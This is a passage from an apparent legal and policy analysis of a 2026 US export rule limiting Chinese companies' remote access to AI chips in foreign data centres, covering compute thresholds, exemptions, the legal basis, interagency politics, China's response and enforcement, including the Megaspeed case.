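This lets BIS control a rental business without directly reversing its 2009 opinion, under which the customer still receives no item from the data centre. BIS now says that the data centre has changed the use of an item it already had.

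### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

An operator that had been renting 5,000 H200s to a Chinese company since 2025 would not change the use of its chips by continuing the rental, so it was doubtful whether any "transfer" would take place. BIS therefore dealt with such operators separately, through the 90-day period in paragraph (b)(3), which ends on 17 February 2027.

The penalty for missing the deadline may reflect the difficulty. BIS threatens the operator's future supply of chips, but does not describe the continued rental as a violation in itself. An AI data centre has to buy new hardware every few years, so the threat is serious even if it can lawfully keep running its old chips.

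The paragraph applies to a "significant volume of compute power", which the rule does not expressly define, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The natural reading is 12 million aggregate TPP, because BIS uses "significant" elsewhere in the rule to describe what section 744.24 restricts. An operator at 6 million can probably rely on that reading, but one at 11.9 million has more reason to ask BIS, especially if it is unsure how to count linked sites.

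Indosat reportedly bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a Shanghai company to use. At the B200's 36,000 TPP each, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. If the arrangement was still running when the rule came out, it needs a licence to continue past February.

Ninety days is a short time for this, because the US government's own deadline for resolving a licence application is also 90 days from registration, and the count can pause while BIS waits for more information. An operator that spent December finding out who owned its customers could therefore miss its deadline even if BIS kept to its timetable.

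BIS's May 2026 guidance, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, includes relief for "bona fide" data centres and covers chips that may have arrived without a necessary licence. Some operators may hope to rely on that relief, but the guidance came six months before section 744.24 and contains no promise that they could go on serving the same customers under later rules.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

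A recommender system is software that chooses what to show someone, such as the next video in an app or a product in an online shop. Chinese companies run some of the world's largest recommender systems, which need many AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded commercial recommender systems from the new licence requirement because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

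A Chinese retailer could therefore use 2,000 H200s in Japan to rank products for its shoppers, although their aggregate TPP of 31.7 million is well over the limit. According to the National Law Review, the computing power must be used only for the recommender system, and the parties must file with BIS.

The "exclusively" condition will be difficult to check. Shops and video apps are busiest in the evening, so a company with spare chips overnight has a reason to train something else on them. The retailer would lose the exclusion if it trained a chatbot overnight, even if the training took only a tenth of the chips' time. The data centre might notice a change in how hard the chips were working but could not easily tell a chatbot from a new recommender, so it may have to rely on the customer's promise and a right to audit.

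The exclusion also appears to cover only section 744.24, so a company that files for it may still be subject to other chip rules. The National Law Review describes the exclusion as part of the new control and does not mention one for the older ownership control, which would apply if the Chinese retailer in Japan used more than half of the data centre. If the data centre were in Malaysia, the destination requirement would apply to new deliveries as well.

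### Training or running a model for a Chinese company

A Chinese company could have a model trained on chips abroad without renting them itself. For example, it could hire an Australian developer, which could rent 2,000 H200s in Japan for the job. The data centre's customer would be the Australian developer, and the Chinese company would never log in.

The control covers this because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies, directly or indirectly. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS's introduction includes customers that train models for such a company or take part in training them. The whole job is for the Chinese client, so all 31.7 million TPP would presumably count. A supplier that knows about the contract would need a licence, as would a data centre that began the work on chips it already had.

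BIS goes further and includes customers that merely provide models to a restricted company. This could affect companies that sell access to a finished model. They usually let other businesses send the model questions over the internet and charge by the amount of text. The buyer receives the model's answers but doesn't control the chips it runs on.

Whether the limit is exceeded then depends on how much of the computing power BIS counts. Suppose an AI company runs its model on 20,000 H200s in Japan, and Chinese businesses account for 2% of the work. Their share is equivalent to 400 chips, or 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit. A 5% share would be equivalent to 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP. If BIS counted the whole cluster because Chinese businesses could use any part of it, the total would be 317 million TPP even with one Chinese customer.

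Counting the share is the better reading, because the limit concerns the power provided to or for restricted companies, and most of that cluster serves other people. But the share changes from hour to hour, and the data centre cannot measure it without its customer's help. A supplier that asks how much of a model's traffic comes from Chinese-owned businesses is unlikely to get a precise answer.

"Providing" a model could also mean handing over a copy. If a French developer trains a model on 2,000 H200s in Norway and later sells the weights to a restricted company in Hangzhou, it has provided that company with a model. Whether the training was "for" the company should depend on what the parties knew when it took place, so a sale first discussed a year later would not bring the training under the controls.

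It is less clear how the rule applies to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer can be almost certain that Chinese companies will use the model, and under the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Read literally, BIS's wording might therefore require a licence for chips used to train any large open-weight model abroad. It is hard to believe that BIS meant this, since in the same rule it abolished the export control on model weights, which had never applied to published weights. It would help if BIS ruled out this reading when it responds to comments.

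### American operators and shared buildings

An American company that runs a data centre in Japan has no special status under section 744.24. Microsoft would need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s in Osaka to Tencent, just as a Japanese operator would. Katten warns that operators in allied countries also have to review their customers.

Many data centres rent out floor space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new control as applying to "operators of advanced chips", which would make the tenant responsible rather than the landlord. That seems right in the ordinary case, because the landlord has no access to the chips and provides no computing power.

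The data centre's landlord still faces some legal risk. The EAR's ban on dealing with items known to be involved in a violation includes storing them, so a landlord that learned of an unlicensed rental and kept the servers running could become involved in someone else's breach. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) advised landlords to find out which chips were in their buildings, who owned them and who had access.

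Shared buildings also make the limit harder to apply. Two unconnected tenants in the same building might each rent out 500 H200s to Chinese companies. Each would provide 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. If "data centre" means the building, both tenants' suppliers could need a licence, although neither tenant would normally know what the other was doing. Measuring unconnected operators separately would be more workable.

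### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company can rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24, because chips that go straight into an American data centre have not left the United States. The National Law Review explains that the section applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country.

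The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have treated the same rentals very differently:

| Chips rented to a Chinese company | January 2024 proposal, never in force | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| By an American company, in Virginia | Identity checks, and reports on some model training | No licence |
| By an American company, in Japan | Identity checks, and reports on some model training | Licence above 12 million TPP |
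| By a Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Nothing, unless it was reselling an American service | Licence above 12 million TPP |

American officials have more power over a data centre in Virginia than over one abroad, because they can inspect it, demand its records and order it to cut off a customer. That is a reason to worry less about rentals there, but these powers only help if officials are monitoring rentals, and section 744.24 does not require the operator to tell BIS that a customer exists. Other laws still apply, including sanctions and the restrictions on Americans who support foreign military intelligence.

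The gap is awkward for companies with data centres both in the United States and abroad. A cloud company might link a data centre in Oregon to one in Tokyo and rent a Chinese customer 500 H200s in each. The control cannot apply to the Oregon chips while they stay in Oregon. But the customer has 15.8 million TPP across the two sites, and if the Oregon chips count towards the total, the company needs a licence for the Tokyo chips.

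## The arguments over restricting rented computing power

Since November 2026 a Chinese company has been able to rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia without a BIS licence, but not in Japan. Whether that makes sense depends on what the United States gains from restricting rentals at all. The case for restricting them runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced computing power matters a great deal for military AI and for the most capable civilian models.
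2. A company that rents this power can do nearly as much with it as one that owns the chips.
3. Chinese companies rent enough of it abroad to make a difference.
4. A licence requirement reduces their access at an acceptable cost.
5. The United States should therefore require licences.

Members of both parties in Congress accept this argument. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that John Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Nvidia and the big cloud companies mostly dispute the fourth premise. Some researchers who favour chip controls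 have doubted the second.

### What the computing power is for

BIS described its 2023 controls as a way to restrict China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) concluded that BIS's main concern that year was keeping the American lead in AI generally.

The evidence is better for the second reason. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would quickly fall behind unless its methods improved just as fast. DeepSeek's complaint about the shortage of advanced American chips also supports this reason.

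Evidence of military benefit is less direct. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model into a tool for gathering military intelligence. A year later, the developer Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Both cases show that a civilian model can serve an army or a spy agency, but the models were American, so limiting Chinese companies' access to chips would not have prevented either case.

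Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips anyway, because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. His argument is plausible for secret work, and more so for rented machines, since an army would have to send its data to a foreign company's data center. But a Chinese developer can train a general model in Malaysia without any military data and download the weights. The army can then adapt the model at home, which takes far less computing power than training it.

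The first premise is therefore fairly safe for leading civilian models, but the military benefit depends on what happens to those models later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now seems to put most weight on keeping a general American lead in AI. He said in November 2026 that American developers had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

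### Renting compared with owning

Leading American developers rent much of their computing power, which shows that a company can build a leading model on rented chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's.

Renting computing power abroad can be inconvenient for Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each in their suitcases, carrying 80 terabytes of training data to servers their employer had rented. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, so a company may have to do some of the work on its customers' records in China. These problems add cost and delay, but the company can still bring the finished model back to China.

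The more serious objection is that a government can monitor rented computing power and cut it off, but can't do either with a chip that has already gone to Shenzhen. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this point in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers. They argued that regulating access would be more precise than restricting chip sales because the government could limit the amount of computing power and suspend access at any time.

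On this view, the United States should prefer that a Chinese company rent chips rather than buy them. If relations worsened, the company would lose access to rented chips within hours but could keep using purchased ones for years.

The advantage exists only if someone is monitoring the customers. Until November 2026 a Malaysian operator had no duty to tell BIS who its customers were, and BIS often had no reason to ask. Cutting off a customer also has no effect on models the customer has already trained. Egan and Heim's argument is much stronger for an American cloud company following American reporting rules than for a small operator in Johor that BIS has never heard of.

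The argument doesn't rule out licensing either. Under section 744.24, BIS could approve a rental on condition that the operator reports what the customer uses and stops service when told to, which would be close to what Egan and Heim wanted. But if BIS refuses nearly every application, customers will move to chips that American officials can't monitor or switch off. The stated policy of case-by-case review allows either outcome.

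### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

Most of the evidence comes from newspapers, which have relied on company documents and people involved in the deals. These are the reports that give a number of chips or servers:

| Customer | Place | Reported chips | Report | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese AI company | Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers, or 2,400 chips at eight per server | The Wall Street Journal, June 2025 | 38 million, if H100s |
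| INF Tech, of Shanghai | Indonesia, through Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | 83 million |
| Tencent | Osaka, through the Japanese company Datasection | About 15,000 Blackwell chips, largely for Tencent | The Financial Times, December 2025 | 540 million |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, through Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s, planned | The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | 1.3 billion |

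Each of these is far above the 12 million limit in section 744.24. Together they total almost 2 billion TPP, equal to about 124,000 H100s, which is somewhat more than xAI installed in Memphis in 2024.

The total could be too high or too low. The ByteDance figure comes from a plan, and the reports do not establish that Tencent had all 15,000 chips at once. The calculation also uses the B200's score for every Blackwell chip. But the total leaves out any deals that reporters did not discover or could not quantify.

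Several reports on Chinese companies' access to computing power give no usable number. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased since the United States restricted the H20 that April. It described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentioned that Nvidia B300s had been found in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

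In August 2024, Reuters examined public tender documents and found smaller cases, in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips or AI models through cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account to use A100s and H100s. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would rent one H100 for about a year. Tender documents are better evidence than anonymous sources, but private companies like ByteDance rarely publish them.

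Nobody seems to have a reliable total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent, partly because companies' announced capital spending doesn't usually include rent. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* says Chinese demand for remote access helped drive the region's data-centre boom, but gives no figure for that demand.

It is also unclear how much of this power goes into training, because a press report about the number of chips doesn't show what they are used for. ByteDance developed TikTok, which has a huge audience outside China, so it has ordinary reasons to run its software near those users.

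Even so, the third premise holds for the largest Chinese companies. The chips in ByteDance's reported plan alone have about 40 times the total TPP of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. But the evidence does not show that Chinese AI as a whole depends on foreign data centres.

### Would the customers go to Huawei?

Nvidia's main argument is that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the controls were spurring China to build its own chip industry.

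The argument applies to rentals too. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps writing its programs for Nvidia's software. If it has to use Huawei's chips instead, its money and bug reports go to Huawei. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak (2026) interviewed the economist Haishi Li of Hong Kong University, who expected higher costs and slower innovation for Chinese AI companies but called the rule "great news" for Chinese chipmakers.

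Li's two predictions are consistent if Huawei's chips are a poor substitute now but improve later. The dispute then depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, pushing more customers towards it raises its prices but not its output, at least for a while.

Chinese AI chips seem to have been scarce in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip at the time, their combined TPP would have been about 2.5 billion. The four reported rentals come to nearly 80% of that, so Huawei could not have replaced them quickly.

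This reply gets weaker each year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Pak that Chinese chipmakers still couldn't meet demand and that developers still preferred Nvidia, but that this could start to change in 2027. The United States may therefore gain a few years of delay but face a stronger Huawei afterwards. That trade-off could be worthwhile only if the next few years matter most for AI, and BIS has not published an estimate that would settle the question.

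Easing the rental rules might not have won Nvidia back many customers in the long run, because the Chinese government wants the country's companies to use Chinese chips regardless of US policy.

Some operators outside China could also switch suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode suggests that Huawei was looking for foreign customers, though a 3,000-chip project is small compared with the Nvidia deals.

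### Lost business and ordinary customers

American cloud companies opposed the AI Diffusion Rule before they faced the November 2026 rule. Ken Glueck of Oracle wrote in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's Brad Smith argued the following month that limits on countries such as Switzerland and Poland would make them doubt American suppliers and turn to China.

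These objections apply only partly to section 744.24. The Diffusion Rule's caps affected every buyer in a second-tier country, but the section affects a Polish or Swiss buyer only if its data centre serves restricted companies. The five-country requirement even gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The American companies do lose large Chinese customers abroad.

For a smaller operator, one such customer can be most of the business. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting out 36,000 chips would bring in about $950 million a year. An operator that loses this customer still has the chips and may find another customer for them, but until it does, a lender that financed the building on the strength of a ByteDance contract will be worried. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that financing is delayed when a borrower can't say when its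 chips will arrive.

Nvidia had already started to adapt earlier in November 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That requirement resembles BIS's more-than-half test, but it does not keep a large operator below the 12 million limit.

The other complaint is that the limit is too low. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much computing power without a licence under its exception for small orders. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is not much for a large business. A Chinese carmaker might use that many to develop driver-assistance software, and a bank might use them to answer customers' questions. Neither use would qualify for the exclusion for recommender systems.

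But raising the limit would allow the work that worries BIS, since even the present limit is high enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. Any limit on TPP has this problem because TPP measures the chips' processing power rather than what they are used for. BIS could reduce the burden on ordinary businesses by excluding more kinds of use, as it did with recommender systems, but it would then have to rely on more promises that nobody can easily check.

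Chinese companies can still rent computing power in the United States or split their work between unconnected operators abroad, so BIS may at most be able to make large training runs abroad slower and more expensive.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Section 744.24 will probably reduce access, because the largest deals are hard to hide and the operators will need American chips. Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how quickly Huawei catches up and how many licences BIS grants, and in late 2026 the rule was too new to judge either.

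### Does ECRA give BIS this power?

Even if restricting rented computing power is good policy, the Commerce Department may not have the power to do it. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorises controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, by Americans or foreigners. It separately lets the government control what Americans do to support nuclear weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence services and a few similar things. It has no such provision for a Malaysian company that sells computing time to a Chinese retailer.

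BIS avoids this difficulty by regulating the chip's use and leaving the service itself alone. How well that works depends on the transaction.

If a supplier sends 1,000 H200s from Taiwan to Japan knowing that the data centre will rent them to Tencent, the shipment is a reexport of goods. BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with the goods, and ECRA clearly allows this.

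The law is less clear if the chips are already in Japan and the operator replaces a German customer with Tencent. ECRA covers changes of end use or end user within a country, but BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud customer receives no item makes it hard to call Tencent the chips' new end user. So BIS has to argue that the end use has changed, even though the operator is still selling computing time.

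Manufacturing offers a reasonable parallel. If a factory in Italy uses an American lathe to make tractor parts and then starts using it to make missile parts, the lathe has a new end use even though it has not moved. The comparison is close if the new cloud customer is designing missiles. If the old and new customers are both training chatbots, the only difference is who is paying, and a court might reasonably doubt that this changes the use of the chip.

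BIS's case is weakest for rentals already under way. These need a licence by February 2027 to continue, but WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered settling the question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act, which Lawler introduced in 2025, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024 that never became law.

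BIS could support the bill and still think that it already had power over data centres abroad, although WilmerHale sees that support as a sign that the agency needed new power. An agency can want a clearer statute without believing that its existing one is inadequate. The bill would also go further than section 744.24 by covering someone who uses a controlled item remotely over a network. It could therefore apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which BIS can't restrict by regulating exports.

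Lawler's own argument for the bill is more awkward for BIS, because he told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. One member's statement in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, but it matches what BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009.

The bill had not become law when the rule came out. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

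They may find the next Congress receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, expects them to press for stricter chip controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

A court challenge would be difficult. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger would have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, and the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. If a court did rule on BIS's authority, it would not defer to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

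The companies with most at stake also have a practical reason not to sue, since they need licences from BIS. A better opportunity for a legal challenge might come if the government prosecuted an operator for changing its customers without a licence. The operator could argue that no transfer had taken place.

### Who wrote the rule

Shortly before BIS released the rule on 16 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing it and suggested that this could help the department answer critics. In its announcement, however, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

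Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but they don't usually announce that someone else wrote them. This rule came with such an announcement, although it was still issued in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called the announcement unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in how the agencies work together, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report.

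WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. They had argued in public the week before about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion of Nvidia chips. Bessent told CNBC that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months and that the decision was up to Commerce. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

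President Trump took neither side. He said there were "two different views" and that he understood both, according to VOA. He also suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reports. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent had pushed the rule through. After the trip to Asia, Bessent played down the split and said everyone was following the President's instructions.

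Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the release, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. He returned after 11 days. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, said the controversy had led to the new rule. His explanation is more convincing for the rule's timing than for its content, since the House had passed its bill ten months earlier and BIS had been asking about cloud services since 2023.

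The rule shows some signs of haste. It doesn't define "significant" or make clear whether several Chinese customers count together, as a more careful draft might have done. Companies can raise these points in their comments, but BIS will decide the answers.

The split could also affect licences. BIS, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department normally review export licence applications, while the Treasury normally does not. If Lutnick's department still prefers to let American companies sell, it could approve many rentals under a rule that the Treasury wrote to stop them. An operator deciding whether to apply would want to know which department will prevail.

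Trump added another uncertainty on 20 November by saying, without giving details, that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. American cloud companies are the easiest alternative for customers in Southeast Asia who can't get chips through a local supplier, so a ban on new foreign sites would make the November rule much harder on those customers.

### China's response

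China had objected before the rule came out. When the United States moved to close chip "loopholes" in the middle of the year, the Commerce Ministry accused it of abusing export controls (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026) but did not threaten any specific response.

Its statement of 17 November went further. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law against people in another. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, but neither named a particular promise.

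The "long-arm" complaint would have more force if China's own rare-earth rules had not made a similar claim a year earlier.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. They may have discussed the rule privately, but neither government announced any change to it.

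They did report some agreement on AI itself. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining them. China's account mentions more cooperation on AI and a plan for a stable relationship. None of this affects which rentals need a licence. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed", which doesn't suggest that he had offered to ease the rule.

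China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in comments carried by NDTV that Beijing needed to stop further American controls but should avoid reimposing its own on rare earths, because that would wreck the trade truce. She thought Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions in Washington and so had a reason to stay close to Trump.

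The United States could also trade the rule away in negotiations. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the broker eToro, told CNA that it might give the country a "fresh bargaining chip", and Bessent had described the H20 in those terms in 2025. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese company turned away by a Malaysian operator in February 2027 could later be able to buy the same chips directly.

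The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, nine days before BIS stops taking comments on the rule.

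## How the rules are enforced outside the United States

BIS can require a data centre in Malaysia to get a licence, but it can't send agents to search the building or seize the servers. International law limits a state's power to enforce rules abroad much more strictly than its power to make rules about conduct there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. BIS therefore needs the host government's help or some form of pressure it can apply from the United States.

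### What BIS can do abroad

The most direct tool is the end-use check, in which an American officer visits a company that has received or will soon receive the goods and compares what is there with the paperwork. The host government has to agree to the visit. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if the government doesn't agree and 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which rules out License Exceptions and requires the company to sign a statement before it receives goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List.

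BIS can also enforce the rules through suppliers, who have to question their customers and resolve red flags before shipping. To stop a particular trade quickly, BIS can send the supplier an "is informed" letter.

| Tool | What it depends on | Effect on a foreign company with no US presence |
|---|---|---|
| End-use check | The host government's consent | Little by itself, but a blocked check can lead to a listing |
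| "Is informed" letter | A supplier that complies | Can end deliveries, even if only the supplier gets the letter |
| Entity List | A decision by US agencies | Suppliers need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS usually refuses |
| Denial order | A past violation, or evidence that one is imminent | Nobody may supply the company with items subject to the EAR |
| Fine | A way to collect the money | Weak, unless the company wants to keep its American suppliers |
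| Criminal charge | An arrest or extradition | Weak against people who stay out of reach |

The maximum civil fine under ECRA is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, the example order of 1,000 H200s is worth $50 million, so shipping it without a necessary licence could bring a fine of up to $100 million. In 2023 BIS fined the California and Singapore subsidiaries of the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. Seagate had reason to pay because it had an American business to protect. A trading company with just a rented office in Kuala Lumpur can ignore a fine, although BIS can respond by cutting off its access to American goods.

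Criminal cases have a similar weakness. In 2011 the United States asked Singapore to extradite Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean accused over American radio parts that had ended up in Iran. Singapore's High Court refused the following year because the charge was not an extraditable offence. Lim later travelled to Indonesia, which arrested him in 2014 and sent him in 2016 to the United States, where he pleaded guilty.

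An Entity List designation or denial order works without foreign courts or police because TSMC, the Taiwanese server makers and the American software companies must comply to keep their own access to US technology. A data-centre operator that loses these suppliers can't expand and may struggle to repair its existing equipment, but it can usually keep running the chips it has already installed. A shell company that has already passed its servers on to someone else loses very little.

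A company can also lose its supply before BIS lists it. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that BIS may examine a reseller's purchases through its supplier's records before contacting the reseller, and that the supplier may then stop selling without public notice.

### Megaspeed: two investigations of one company

Both happened to Megaspeed. The Singapore company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is more than twice the figure The New York Times had given in October 2025. At $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 92,000 chips, but import figures don't show whether any of the hardware went on to China.

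The US and Singaporean governments investigated the company separately:

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | BIS visits Megaspeed and interviews its chief executive, Alice Huang | Police interview her the same day and impound her passport |
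| February 2026 | | Police give her a warning and let her leave |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | The investigation of the company continues |

The American dates come from the Department of Justice's (2026) joint statement with the Commerce Department, published on 17 November. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS acted.

The US Justice Department calls the June 2025 visit an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" check in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). "Voluntary" describes the legal position more accurately, because BIS had no power to enter the premises without permission.

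The ministry adds that Singapore did not know of the American interest in Megaspeed until that visit. Two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months without sharing information. They needed to share it because the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. Singapore's police wanted to know whether someone had then sent the servers elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations, but much of the evidence was in other countries.

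The American server maker Super Micro had some of it, but the ministry says the company gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September. They say they have received little. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, declined to guess at the reason but said law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information. One possible ground is that American prosecutors were building their own case against people connected with Super Micro.

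In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

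Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. The US departments announced no charges in their statement and promised only to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". By late November 2026, neither government had publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

### What the Entity List entry means

To list a company under the EAR, BIS needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It therefore did not need proof to list Megaspeed and six other businesses on 23 November. According to The Straits Times, BIS cited the "significant risk" of the seven "being or becoming involved" in diversion. That wording would fit a company whether or not it had already diverted chips.

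Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, was among the other six. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing. Lending money to a chip buyer is not diversion, but BIS has an obvious reason to ask about a lender that could take over a data centre full of H200s.

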